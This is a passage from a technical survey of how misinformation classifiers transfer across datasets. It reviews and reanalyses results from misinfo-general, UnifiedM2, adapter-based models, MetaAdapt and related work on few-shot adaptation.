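The smaller differences may be noise because the test sets seem tiny. The two sentiment scores for PHEME equal exactly 26/29 and 9/29, so that test may have used only 29 tweets. A fall of 17 out of 29 is still far more than chance would produce. COCO's jump from 50% to 100% with reversed style probably means very few texts were left after the selection.

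The test also creates the correlation whose effect it measures. In the full PHEME dataset, fake and real items have similar distributions of sentiment, style, topic and perplexity, so an ordinary PHEME classifier would gain little by relying on them. A large drop in score on this test means that a classifier would be vulnerable if its training data contained such a correlation. Someone with a real source dataset should first measure how strongly each feature correlates with the label there.

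### Changing one thing at a time

A real target dataset differs from the source in many ways at once, so researchers cannot tell from the drop in score which difference matters. Verhoeven and colleagues built misinfo-general to separate these differences. They started with 7.2 million articles in the NELA collections for 2017 to 2022 and removed duplicates, unreadable pages, social media posts and sites that mostly republish other outlets, which left 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. They also masked web addresses, Twitter handles and each publisher's references to itself, although bylines and requests for donations remain.

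Articles count as unreliable if Media Bias/Fact Check puts their publisher in one of three categories: "questionable source" (extreme bias or propaganda), "conspiracy-pseudoscience" or satire. Of the 2020 articles, 19% come from questionable sources, 9% from conspiracy-pseudoscience publishers and under 1% from satire publishers. The other 71% count as reliable.

Verhoeven and colleagues then made six kinds of split, each of which withholds one kind of article from training:

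- **Time:** train on one year and test on other years, using only publishers that were also in the training set.
- **Event:** withhold every article that mentions a COVID-19 keyword.
- **Topic:** group each year's articles into ten topics and withhold the smallest topics, up to about 20% of the articles.
- **Publisher:** withhold the publishers with the fewest articles, again up to about 20%.
- **Political leaning:** withhold all left-leaning or all right-leaning publishers, and train on the other side and the centre.
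- **Misinformation type:** withhold all questionable sources or all conspiracy-pseudoscience sites, and divide the reliable articles at random.

They used one classifier throughout, a mostly frozen DeBERTaV3, and repeated every split except the event split for each of the six years. In the table, the home score is the MCC on articles of the same kind as the training data, and the away score is the MCC on the withheld kind:

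| Withheld from training | Home | Away |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| COVID-19 articles | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publishers with the fewest articles | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy-pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Questionable sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

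### New events, years and topics

The classifier's score did not fall on COVID-19 news, although the pandemic brought many new words and the news in the encoder's pretraining data ended in February 2019. Verhoeven and colleagues explain that established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they had written about earlier events. This fits the labels, which are based on publisher ratings. A publisher's rating stays the same when it starts covering a virus, so a classifier that recognises a type of publisher keeps its score. In PHEME, where the rumours themselves are labelled, RoBERTa lost almost 60 points of macro-F1 on an unseen event. The COVID-19 result is therefore weak evidence about datasets that label claims.

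Most of the loss over time occurs on the oldest data. Classifiers trained on any later year score between 0.26 and 0.34 on articles from 2017, while those trained on 2020, 2021 or 2022 score between 0.45 and 0.47 on articles from the other two years. The 2017 collection has only 92 publishers. Most of them also appear in the later collections, but from 2020 on they make up less than a fifth of the publishers. The collections from 2020 to 2022 have mostly the same publishers as one another. Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the collections changed more than the publishers' styles did. Zhou and colleagues found no clear decline when they trained on NELA articles from 2018 and tested on each month of 2019.

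Withholding topics and withholding small publishers each lowered MCC by about 0.1. Small publishers tend to cover fewer topics, so both drops could reflect the same effect. But the two test sets overlap only slightly more than random selections would, so the effects seem to be separate.

### New publishers and publisher diversity

The publisher result looks mild next to the 17-point drop in accuracy that Zhou and colleagues reported for RoBERTa. This is partly because the average counts every article equally, which gives small publishers little weight. In each year the most prolific tenth of publishers wrote 40 to 60% of the articles. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore fitted a regression to the accuracy for each publisher. Each tenfold increase in a publisher's training articles multiplies the odds of classifying its articles correctly by 1.91. A publisher with 1,000 training articles thus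 has about 3.6 times the odds of one with 10 (Verhoeven and colleagues give 3.82, which doubles 1.91 instead of squaring it).

The other reason is that misinfo-general has many publishers to learn from. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the publisher experiment with the same test set, but trained on only the one, two or three most prolific publishers in each rating category. The training sets still contained hundreds of thousands of articles. With one publisher per category, the gap between the home and away scores grew from about 0.1 to about 0.5 on average. The gap shrank as they added publishers, and it varied much more from year to year when there were few.

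This matters for every benchmark that has only a few outlets in one class. ISOT is the extreme case because its true class comes from one publisher, Reuters. Adding more Reuters articles would not help much, since in the experiment a very large training set from a few publishers still transferred badly. Training on a few publishers can also widen the gap by raising the home score as well as lowering the away score, because a few publishers are easy to tell apart. It is therefore better to compare two training sets by their away scores than by their gaps.

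Verhoeven and colleagues tested how much of the classifier's skill came from recognising publishers by training the same model to name an article's publisher. It reached an MCC of only 0.18 and a macro-F1 of 0.04, so it could recognise only the most prolific publishers. They conclude that recognising publishers cannot fully explain the classifier's score of 0.46 on reliability.

This seems right for their classifier, but it may not hold for others. Zhou and colleagues found that RoBERTa could memorise arbitrary labels for websites in the same family of collections with 95% accuracy. They trained on the full article for ten passes, whereas Verhoeven and colleagues froze most of their encoder and masked many identifying phrases. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most. Anyone who fine-tunes a whole encoder on misinfo-general should repeat the publisher-naming test on it. A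 classifier can also do well at predicting the label without being able to name the publisher, because it only needs to recognise a group of similar publishers.

For some publishers, a classifier's confidence depends heavily on whether their articles were in the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues trained on the 2021 articles 15 times and left each publisher out of five of the runs. For most publishers, the classifier's confidence hardly changed. The largest losses were mostly for big, reliable outlets, including the BBC and CBS News, so a classifier trained without them would be less sure that their articles are reliable.

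### Why questionable sources are harder than conspiracy sites

A classifier can catch conspiracy-pseudoscience sites without having trained on them, but it misses most questionable sources if it never trained on those. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that questionable sources deliberately imitate reliable news, while conspiracy sites cover quite different topics and are easier to spot. If so, a classifier trained on questionable sources learns subtle cues that also work on conspiracy sites, but training on conspiracy sites doesn't teach it those cues.

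Their regression, however, predicts that the classifier gets 79% of articles right for conspiracy-pseudoscience sites in the political centre, but only about 32% for those on the left or right. The second figure is close to the 31% for right-leaning questionable sources. Conspiracy sites may be easy to recognise mainly when they write about topics like alternative medicine and stay out of party politics.

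Questionable sources also supply about twice as many articles as conspiracy sites, so withholding them removes roughly two-thirds of the unreliable training examples and changes the class shares. Verhoeven and colleagues write that the class shares stay roughly the same across their splits, but their F1 scores do not fit this. When they withhold questionable sources, the F1 of the reliable class is 0.94 in-domain and 0.62 out-of-domain. When they withhold right-leaning publishers, it falls from 0.95 to 0.60.

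The effect of class shares on MCC is possible to calculate. Let $r_1$ be the recall on unreliable articles, $r_0$ the recall on reliable ones, $\pi$ the share of unreliable articles, and $q = \pi r_1 + (1-\pi)(1-r_0)$ the share that the classifier flags. Then

$$\text{MCC} = (r_1 + r_0 - 1)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}$$

Each row's MCC and its two F1 scores are enough to solve for $\pi$, $r_1$ and $r_0$. The published scores are averages over six years, so the results are approximate:

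| Withheld | Unreliable share, home → away | Recall on unreliable articles, home → away | MCC at home | MCC with home recalls and away shares | MCC away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning publishers | 13% → 60% | 46% → 15% | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Questionable sources | 14% → 58% | 27% → 14% | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

In both rows, the change in class shares accounts for about 0.08 of the fall, which is a fifth of the drop for right-leaning publishers and two-fifths for questionable sources. The rest comes from lower recall. The same calculation works for any source and target benchmark and needs only the confusion matrices from both test sets.

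Part of the remaining loss could still come from training on fewer unreliable articles. A fairer comparison would withhold each type in turn while keeping the number of unreliable training articles the same.

Articles from right-leaning publishers are hard to classify even when those publishers are in the training data. The regression predicts that the classifier labels 79% of articles from reliable right-leaning publishers correctly, against 93% for reliable centre publishers. It would wrongly flag about one article in five from the first group and one in fourteen from the second. This difference may matter more to a platform than the average score.

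### What publisher labels leave out

The six splits show which changes in the texts hurt this classifier, but they don't measure how well it finds false articles. Applying the results to article labels also relies on Verhoeven and colleagues' assumption that the same changes would hurt a classifier trained on those labels. This is plausible for new publishers and topics, but the COVID-19 result shows that it may fail for new events, because a publisher's label doesn't depend on the events its articles cover.

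The labels also come from one source at one time. Verhoeven and colleagues applied ratings from October 2024 to articles published up to seven years earlier. A few sites, including Infinite Unknown, had changed owners by the time they were rated. The ratings reflect a US view of the news, which Verhoeven and colleagues consider a particular problem for outlets from countries at odds with the United States. The articles also stop at the end of 2022, before most text written by language models.

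They also tried only one way of turning the ratings into two classes. They counted satire as unreliable, although most experts in Altay and colleagues' survey did not regard it as misinformation. The regression predicts that the classifier labels most satire as reliable, getting only 7% of left-leaning and 14% of right-leaning satire articles right. Satire makes up under 2% of the articles in every year, so moving it to the other class would barely change the overall scores, but it would matter to anyone using the classifier on a platform with a lot of satire.

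### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Forty words or a date predict the source labels | The makers collected the two classes around different events or at different times | Split by event, claim or date, mask the words, and retrain |
| A word-counting model does about as well as a large encoder | Surface features are enough for the source labels | Read the highest-weighted words and edit them in test texts |
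| The score is high on a random split and much lower on unseen publishers | The classifier recognises publishers | Shuffle the labels among publishers, then add publishers to each class |
| The score falls for one political leaning or one type of site | The training data lack that group | Withhold each group in turn, with equal numbers of misinformation examples |
| Accuracy is about 50% on true articles after somebody falsifies half of them | The classifier ignores the facts in the text | Compare it with a system that searches for evidence |
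| Recall for each class is the same on both datasets, but macro-F1 or MCC is lower | Label shift | Recalculate the score with the target's class shares and adjust the cutoff |
| The score is far below chance | Reversed label codes or nearly opposite label rules | Check the codes on 20 texts by hand |
| A classifier trained on the target also scores badly | Noisy labels, or texts that do not contain enough to settle them | Read 50 target texts and measure how often two people agree |
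| Publishers, topics and class shares match, but the drop remains | Concept shift | Relabel 100 target texts under the source's rule |

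## Training on several kinds of misinformation and adapting with 10 to 50 examples

How well few-shot transfer works depends heavily on the encoder's earlier training. In 2021, Lee and colleagues proposed training one encoder on several kinds of misinformation at once, then adapting it to new kinds. Their model, UnifiedM2, is old for this field, but they tested it directly on this kind of transfer.

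### One encoder with four heads

UnifiedM2 learns from BASIL's biased sentences, the BuzzFeed-Webis articles, PHEME's rumours and the Clickbait Challenge headlines. Lee and colleagues trained it as follows:

1. One RoBERTa encoder with 355 million parameters reads the texts from all four datasets, cut off at 128 word pieces.
2. Each dataset has its own classification head, a small network of a few layers.
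3. Training repeats examples from the smaller datasets until all four supply roughly equal numbers.
4. The cross-entropy losses of the tasks are added up, $L = \sum_t L_t$, and each update changes the encoder and the heads together.
5. After this joint training, each head gets a second round of training on its own dataset.

To label a new text, a user runs only the head for the label they want, so the same text can get different labels under different rules.

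Lee and colleagues compared UnifiedM2 with RoBERTa models that each learned from a single dataset. These are averages over three runs:

| Dataset | RoBERTa, one dataset: accuracy | F1 | UnifiedM2: accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIL | 72.8 | 65.5 | 81.0 | 70.2 |
| BuzzFeed-Webis | 84.3 | 74.9 | 85.4 | 73.9 |
| PHEME | 87.6 | 86.9 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Clickbait Challenge | 84.4 | 77.4 | 86.3 | 78.7 |

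The F1 score rises by about five points on BASIL and PHEME and by one on clickbait, but falls by one on the articles. Some of the gain on BASIL may come from two extra sets of BASIL labels that Lee and colleagues also trained on, rather than from the other datasets. These labels mark whether the bias lies in the wording or in the information, and whether it is positive or negative.

### Which datasets help with rumours

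To find out where the gain on PHEME came from, Lee and colleagues trained the model on PHEME with every combination of the other three datasets:

| Datasets added to PHEME | F1 on PHEME |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9 |
| BASIL | 85.4 |
| Clickbait | 87.8 |
| BuzzFeed-Webis | 78.7 |
| BASIL and BuzzFeed-Webis | 87.5 |
| BASIL and clickbait | 90.5 |
| BuzzFeed-Webis and clickbait | 87.8 |
| All three | 92.5 |

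Adding clickbait to the training data raises the score by 0.9 to 9.1 points, whatever else the data includes. Adding the BuzzFeed-Webis articles to PHEME alone lowers the score by 8.2 points, but adding them to a mixture that already includes BASIL raises it by about two. This version of PHEME has only 1,705 tweets, so its test set can't be large, and a difference of a point or two may be only a few tweets.

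The dataset that helps most has labels unrelated to truth. BuzzFeed-Webis is the only one of the three whose labels, like PHEME's, indicate whether content is true, yet pairing it with PHEME gives the worst results. If detecting misinformation were a single task, BuzzFeed-Webis would be more likely to help most. Lee and colleagues attribute the result to the form of the texts: the headlines are short and sensational, like many tweets, while the articles are long and mix formal and sensational styles. They suggest that the articles help in the larger mixtures because more varied data makes the model more robust.

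Another possible explanation is that examples are repeated. To match the 19,538 clickbait headlines, the 1,705 PHEME tweets have to appear about eleven times each, and to match BASIL nearly five times. BuzzFeed-Webis is about as big as PHEME, so it causes almost no repetition. The model may therefore do better on PHEME with clickbait partly because it trains on the rumours for longer. Averaged over the possible orders of adding the three datasets, clickbait contributes 4.3 points, BASIL 3.0 and BuzzFeed-Webis −1.7, so the larger datasets contribute more. A fair control would be a large set of short texts unrelated to misinformation, such as product reviews labelled by sentiment. If that helped as much as clickbait, the gain would not be evidence that different kinds of misinformation have anything in common.

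These results support training on many tasks that share some useful features, with a separate output for each, but not pooling the datasets under one "misinformation" label. *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media* (2025), a later attempt at a general model, also keeps the categories apart. Its classifier sorts posts with images and text into five classes. Its average F1 is 82.2, ranging from 66.5 for posts with manipulated text to 89.9 for real posts.

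### Rumours about a new event

The PHEME scores above come from tweets about the same events as the training data. For a harder test, Lee and colleagues trained the UnifiedM2 encoder without any rumours, then fine-tuned it on eight of PHEME's nine events and tested it on the ninth, rotating through all nine. "RoBERTa" here is the encoder without misinformation training:

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
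|---|---|---|
| Earlier model from 2019 | 48.3 | 41.8 |
| Earlier model from 2020 | 39.6 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa | 47.1 | 33.9 |
| UnifiedM2 | 64.7 | 44.7 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise accuracy, on which UnifiedM2 leads the earlier models by 16 and 25 points. Its macro-F1 is two points below the 2020 model's. The 2020 model's two figures may have been swapped, since accuracy is well above macro-F1 in all three other rows. If so, UnifiedM2 leads on both measures.

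It is also unclear whether the models chose between two labels or three. Lee and colleagues dropped the unverified rumours in their main experiments, which leaves two. Always answering "true" across the whole dataset would then give 62.6% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 38.5, and UnifiedM2 would be barely better than that. With three labels, always answering "true" would give 44% accuracy and a macro-F1 of about 21, so UnifiedM2's result would be a real improvement. Either way, its scores are far below the 92.5 it reaches on familiar events.

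### Adapting to a new dataset

Lee and colleagues then adapted the encoder to five tasks it had not trained on: propaganda, fake news articles from PolitiFact, fake news headlines from BuzzFeed, and the two CovidTwitter questions. For each task they:

1. kept the trained encoder and attached a new head,
2. drew 10, 25 or 50 labelled texts at random from the new dataset,
3. trained on these with the same settings as before, without searching for better ones,
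4. tested on all the remaining texts, and
5. repeated this three times with different examples and averaged the scores.

They did the same with RoBERTa without misinformation training, and with the four RoBERTa models that had each learned one dataset. For the latter they report the average of the four. Each cell below gives the macro-F1 of plain RoBERTa, then the single-dataset average, then UnifiedM2:

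| Task | 10 examples | 25 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 45.1 / 55.5 / 56.2 | 56.4 / 60.7 / 62.5 | 56.4 / 65.5 / 72.9 |
| Fake articles | 33.0 / 38.7 / 42.4 | 35.0 / 58.1 / 53.1 | 35.0 / 67.3 / 74.2 |
| Fake headlines | 34.1 / 64.1 / 55.4 | 33.9 / 66.6 / 67.0 | 33.9 / 73.5 / 71.4 |
| COVID-19 check-worthiness | 52.2 / 55.2 / 61.7 | 37.3 / 62.5 / 66.4 | 37.3 / 65.6 / 73.2 |
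| COVID-19 falsehood | 46.9 / 48.0 / 54.3 | 46.4 / 51.2 / 56.3 | 46.4 / 54.0 / 59.7 |
| **Average** | 42.3 / 52.3 / 54.0 | 41.8 / 59.8 / 61.1 | 41.8 / 65.2 / 70.3 |

UnifiedM2 beats the single-dataset average in 12 of the 15 cells. Its average lead is 1.7 points with 10 examples, 1.2 with 25 and 5.1 with 50, though three runs per cell are few for leads of this size. The single-dataset average is the expected score from picking one of the four source models at random. Lee and colleagues don't report the four models' scores separately, so it is unclear whether, for example, the clickbait model would have beaten UnifiedM2 on fake headlines.

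The lead over plain RoBERTa is much larger, at 28 points with 50 examples, but it is probably weak evidence about the effect of misinformation training. Plain RoBERTa has identical scores with 25 and 50 examples on every task, and on four of the five tasks it scores about the same as a classifier that always predicts one class. The training settings could explain this. If they carried over unchanged, the batch size was 32 and training ran for at most 15 passes, which allows at most 15 updates with 10 or 25 examples and 30 with 50. The optimiser, Adam, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per update, which is 0.000005 here. After 15 updates, a weight would have moved by less than 0.0001, while weights in a new head typically start at around 0.02. The new head would hardly change, so the classifier would depend almost entirely on the encoder already separating the classes.

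### Adapters and linguistic features

Merenda and Gómez Pérez repeated the five tasks with RoBERTa, but without first training on other misinformation datasets. They inserted small layers called adapters into the pretrained encoder and trained only those layers and the head. They set the learning rate to 0.0001, twenty times Lee and colleagues' value, and allowed 30 passes over the training data.

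Their full model also uses the rule-based scores for emotion, sentiment, hate speech and style described earlier. For each text it:

1. averages the encoder's outputs into one vector,
2. collects the scores that correlate with the label at p ≤ 0.05 into a second vector,
3. computes a weight for each entry of the two vectors, so that training can decide how much each source counts, and
4. passes the weighted vectors to a final layer that chooses between the two labels.

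The cells below give the macro-F1 of the adapters alone, then of the adapters with the linguistic features:

| Task | 10 examples | 25 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 38.4 / 60.2 | 50.9 / 63.3 | 63.5 / 68.6 |
| Fake articles | 69.9 / 71.0 | 76.3 / 82.0 | 78.4 / 74.9 |
| Fake headlines | 33.6 / 35.4 | 77.5 / 74.9 | 77.8 / 76.8 |
| COVID-19 check-worthiness | 67.6 / 68.0 | 58.2 / 70.0 | 70.0 / 74.9 |
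| COVID-19 falsehood | 45.6 / 45.6 | 45.9 / 45.9 | 45.9 / 71.5 |
| **Average** | 51.0 / 56.0 | 61.7 / 67.2 | 67.1 / 73.3 |

Adapters alone average 61.7 with 25 examples and 67.1 with 50, compared with 41.8 for Lee and colleagues' plain RoBERTa. Both start from the same pretrained encoder and use no other misinformation data, so the training method probably accounts for most of the difference. The adapters are about level with UnifiedM2 with 25 examples and three points behind it with 50, so UnifiedM2's 30,854 labelled texts from other datasets seem to add little when training on the target examples is well tuned. But the two studies used different versions of some datasets. Lee and colleagues list 21,230 propaganda sentences and 240 BuzzFeed headlines, while Merenda and Gómez Pérez list 1,594 and 170.

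With the linguistic features, the model's average is two to six points above UnifiedM2's. Merenda and Gómez Pérez call this consistent superiority, but their model is ahead in only 11 of 15 comparisons, and with 10 examples it is 20 points behind on fake headlines. They also describe choosing the features by their correlation with the labels across a whole dataset, and don't mention repeating the choice with only the training examples. With eight training texts, a correlation would have to be above 0.7 to reach p = 0.05. If they chose the features on the full dataset, the labels of test texts influenced the model, and "10 examples" understates how many labels it used.

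With all the training data, the features make less difference. On UnifiedM2's own four datasets, the adapters average an F1 of 78.4 without the features and 79.5 with them, compared with 78.8 for UnifiedM2.

### Training a model to adapt

Meta-learning trains a classifier to adapt to new tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains it only to do well on the source task. The training program repeatedly adapts a copy of the model on a small batch, measures how well the adapted copy performs on other examples, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next adaptation works better.

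Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Detect Few-Shot-Few-Clue Misinformation*, treat each topic as a separate task. Their model reads a tweet together with "clues", which are the reactions of other users to it. It holds shared starting weights $\theta$ for all topics and adapts them to a new topic from six true and six false tweets. They were concerned that a new topic might have little in common with the old ones, so they measure its similarity $z$ to the training topics by comparing word frequencies and word meanings, and start from

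$$\phi = z\,\theta + (1-z)\,\theta_{\text{rand}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{rand}}$ is random. A similar topic starts close to the shared weights and gets as few as two updates. A dissimilar one starts closer to random and gets up to eight.

The model was 85.7% accurate on Twitter15, 86.1% on Twitter16 and 75.7% on PHEME, three to five points above the best of seven other models. Each test adapted the model to new topics within one dataset, where the labels follow the same rule throughout. Even the test with few labelled statements used 60% to 100% of the training data, which for Twitter15 is several hundred tweets. Accuracy generally rose with more data for every model, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that labelling more statements is the most effective way to improve accuracy.

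### MetaAdapt

Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *MetaAdapt*, go from one dataset to another. They assume a large labelled source dataset and 10 labelled target texts per class, so their "10-shot" setting has 20 labelled texts, twice as many as Lee and colleagues' smallest. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw three random batches from the source. For each batch $i$, start from the current weights $\theta$ and take three ordinary training steps, which gives adapted weights $\phi_i$.
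2. Compute the loss of each $\phi_i$ on the 20 target texts, $\mathcal{L}(\phi_i, X'_t)$.
3. Work out how that target loss would change if the *original* weights $\theta$ changed. This gradient, $g_i = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\phi_i, X'_t)$, has to be traced back through the steps that led from $\theta$ to $\phi_i$, so it needs second derivatives and is expensive.
4. Give each batch a weight $s_i$ according to whether its training steps moved the model in a direction that also lowers the target loss, and update $\theta$:

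$$s_i = \frac{e^{\cos(\theta - \phi_i,\; g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(\theta - \phi_j,\; g_j)/\tau}} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \sum_i s_i\, g_i$$

Here $\beta$ is a learning rate and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour the best batch. With $\tau = 0.2$ and similarities of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1, the three batches would get weights of 0.86, 0.12 and 0.03. (Yue and colleagues write $\phi_i - \theta$ instead of $\theta - \phi_i$. Taken literally, that would favour the least helpful batches, so it is presumably a slip of notation.)

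They used five source datasets (FEVER, LIAR, PHEME, GossipCop and a collection of fake news articles called GettingReal) and three targets about COVID-19. CoAID and ANTiVax are familiar from earlier tests, and Constraint is a third dataset. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls for the two classes, which is 0.5 for a constant predictor. All rows except the last are averages over the five sources:

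| Method | CoAID | Constraint | ANTiVax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source training only | 0.551 | 0.567 | 0.528 |
| Then ordinary fine-tuning on 20 target texts | 0.617 | 0.506 | 0.559 |
| CANMD | 0.656 | 0.721 | 0.680 |
| ACLR | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.750 |
| ProtoNet | 0.739 | 0.735 | 0.688 |
| MAML | 0.800 | 0.813 | 0.823 |
| MetaAdapt | 0.825 | 0.822 | 0.884 |
| RoBERTa trained on the full target training set | 0.889 | 0.970 | 0.932 |

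CANMD and ACLR try to make the encoder's features similar across source and target data. ProtoNet represents each class by the average of its examples and assigns each input to the class with the nearer average. MAML is the general meta-learning method that MetaAdapt extends, and it accounts for most of the improvement. The similarity weighting adds one to six points, and removing it from MetaAdapt lowers performance by about one to two.

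The experiment doesn't clearly show how much the source data helped. MAML's results barely depend on the source. On ANTiVax, it scores between 0.819 and 0.826 with all five source datasets, even though they range from claims about Wikipedia to full news articles. Yue and colleagues also don't include a RoBERTa classifier trained only on the 20 target texts. The closest comparison is LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on just those texts, which scored 0.749, 0.724 and 0.742. LLaMA did better than ordinary fine-tuning after source training, and better than CANMD on all three targets.

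MetaAdapt also needed more than 20 labels. Yue and colleagues took the 20 examples from the target's validation set and used the remaining labeled examples in that set to choose the best model. Someone with only 20 labels cannot choose a model this way.

MetaAdapt has done less well in a later test by other researchers. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RAAR*, ran five cross-domain methods on difficult parts of three datasets: AMTCele (fake news and celebrity stories), PHEME and COCO. No method did well on all three:

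| Method | AMTCele | PHEME | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDFEND | 0.630 | 0.420 | 0.662 |
| EDDFN | 0.678 | 0.278 | 0.680 |
| MOSE | 0.330 | 0.534 | 0.348 |
| CANMD | 0.342 | 0.481 | 0.579 |
| MetaAdapt | 0.677 | 0.433 | 0.487 |

These should all be macro-F1 scores, but MetaAdapt's 0.677 looks like the F1 of one class. Its listed accuracy, precision and recall fit a balanced test set with a macro-F1 of about 0.59. Liu and colleagues define the task as predicting an unseen domain from labelled source domains, so MetaAdapt may have had less target data than its design assumes. Still, the ranking of methods on one set of COVID-19 targets does not hold on these datasets.

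### Making datasets indistinguishable

Some methods, such as domain-adversarial training, need no target labels. In this method, a second head learns to predict which dataset a text comes from. The sign of that head's gradient is reversed before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the datasets harder to tell apart. *MOMENTA* (Abdollahinejad, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a model for posts with text and images, and gradually increases the strength of the reversal so that the encoder learns the main task first.

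Domain-adversarial training can help with covariate shift, for instance by discouraging the encoder from using a platform's jargon. It doesn't help with concept shift, because aligning the features of two datasets doesn't resolve differences in how they label the same text. It can do harm when the proportion of misinformation differs between datasets. If it is 90% in one and 10% in another, any feature that predicts misinformation well also predicts the dataset, and the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to discard it. Abdollahinejad and colleagues report accuracies from 90.5% to 96.5% on four benchmarks, but they measured these on each benchmark's own test split, so the figures don't show how well the model would do on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

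### Choosing a source model

Someone with a new dataset and 10 to 50 labels has to make several decisions that published scores often don't show, starting with which trained model to adapt. With so few labels, the model that scores best on the target examples is mostly the luckiest one, so it makes sense to choose beforehand, based on the label rules and the form of the texts. The PHEME combinations suggest that a source dataset with texts of similar length and style may be better than one with similar labels but very different texts.

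*Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) offers some evidence that transfer depends on the source dataset. Its method finds a direction in a language model's internal activations that separates false from true claims in one dataset, then uses that direction on another. Directions from LIAR and FACTORS lost 5 to 10% of their accuracy when each was applied to the other dataset. Directions from a third dataset, AVeriTeC, lost up to 20% on FACTORS and gave inconsistent results on LIAR. The paper suggests that datasets with plain statements and balanced labels transfer better, which is plausible, but three datasets are too few to establish it.

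If no source is clearly close to the target, plain RoBERTa with adapters is a reasonable starting point. It is also a necessary comparison, because without it nobody can tell whether the source training helped.

### Choosing what to update

Training only the head takes little compute and is stable, but it works only if the encoder's features already separate the classes. Training the whole network can create new features, but a few dozen examples barely constrain it. Training adapters falls between these two approaches.

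Prompt learning avoids the new head by turning classification into the fill-in-the-blank exercise that the encoder learned in pretraining. For example, the researcher can add "This story is ___" after an article and compare the probabilities of "fake" and "real". The network then starts with some information about what the labels mean, whereas a new head starts from random weights. *COOL* (2024) combines prompt learning with outside facts that may support or contradict the story, in the same setting as MetaAdapt, with a full source dataset and a handful of target labels.

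With a large language model, the examples can go into the prompt without changing any weights. The gains seem to level off quickly. For WhatsApp messages about vaccines, *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters improved clearly with the first few examples, then stopped improving at about eight. On financial misinformation, *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) found that eight examples raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 45.2% to 57.5%, while smaller models got worse as the number of examples grew. The best result of any model was 58.4%.

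### Choosing which texts to label

Lee and colleagues drew their examples at random, which can leave out a rare class entirely. In the version of the COVID-19 falsehood task that Merenda and Gómez Pérez used, 37 of 260 tweets contain a false claim. Ten tweets drawn at random would include no false claim 21% of the time, leaving the classifier with no examples of that class.

Yue and colleagues took equal numbers from each class, which guarantees that both are represented. But someone would have to label about 35 tweets to find five with false claims, so a balanced set of 10 examples requires about 35 labels. It would be better to train on all 35 and give the rare class more weight in the loss.

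Balanced examples also teach the classifier the wrong class shares. CoAID is about 91% true. MetaAdapt's source-trained model was 86.8% accurate on it with no target examples. With one example per class, accuracy fell to 45.0%, while balanced accuracy rose from 0.551 to 0.594. Yue and colleagues attribute the fall to the large difference between the domains. The two measures together imply that recall fell from about 94% to 42% on true texts and rose from about 16% to 77% on false ones, so the adapted classifier labeled most texts false. Someone who knows the real class shares can correct this by rescaling the classifier's predicted odds, as for any label shift.

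Active learning uses the current model to choose which texts people label. *Few Labels with Active Learning* uses margin sampling, which picks the texts where the probabilities of the two most likely labels are closest. Annotators would label a text with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 before one with 0.95 and 0.05. *Active Multi-source Domain Adaptation for Multimodal Fake News Detection* describes a system that starts from several source datasets and also selects a small subset of the target data for labeling.

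Margin sampling, which picks the texts the model is least sure about, is sensible when the label rule stays the same and the texts change. It is riskier when the label rule changes (concept shift), because the source model may be confidently wrong about the texts whose labels differ, such as satire, and margin sampling would never select them. Someone who doesn't yet know which kind of shift they have should choose at least the first 20 texts to label at random.

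### Choosing whether to hold examples back

Researchers normally use validation texts to decide when to stop training a classifier. Merenda and Gómez Pérez set aside 20% of each small sample for this, so a classifier given "10 examples" trained on eight. Accuracy on the other two could only be 0, 50 or 100%, which is too coarse to guide that decision. With 50 examples, the classifier trained on 40 and had 10 for validation.

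It is better to choose the learning rate, the number of passes and the head in advance, using a different dataset with thousands of labels. Researchers can repeatedly draw random samples of 10 or 50 examples from it, train on them with several settings, and keep the settings that work best on the rest. They can then train once on the real target with all its labels, since none are needed for tuning, although settings that suit one dataset may be somewhat off for another. The practice samples should be the same size as the real one, because Lee and colleagues' settings from large datasets probably were not suitable for 10 examples.

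### How many examples to collect

There is little evidence on how many labels are enough. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies how Reddit users respond to misinformation, notes that little empirical work addresses this question for its task. Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of model and found that fine-tuned classifiers perform poorly on other domains, and that architectures designed for cross-domain use reduce this problem but need a lot of data.

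The published learning curves do at least allow a comparison between better methods and more labels. MetaAdapt's balanced accuracy, averaged over its three targets, grows like this:

| Labelled target texts | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

UnifiedM2 gains 16 points between 10 and 50 examples, and the adapters with linguistic features gain 17. With the same number of examples, the two methods differ by at most six points. If someone has 10 labeled examples, labeling another 40 is likely to help more than changing the method, and for short texts the labeling may take only an afternoon.

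## Checking what a few-shot score shows

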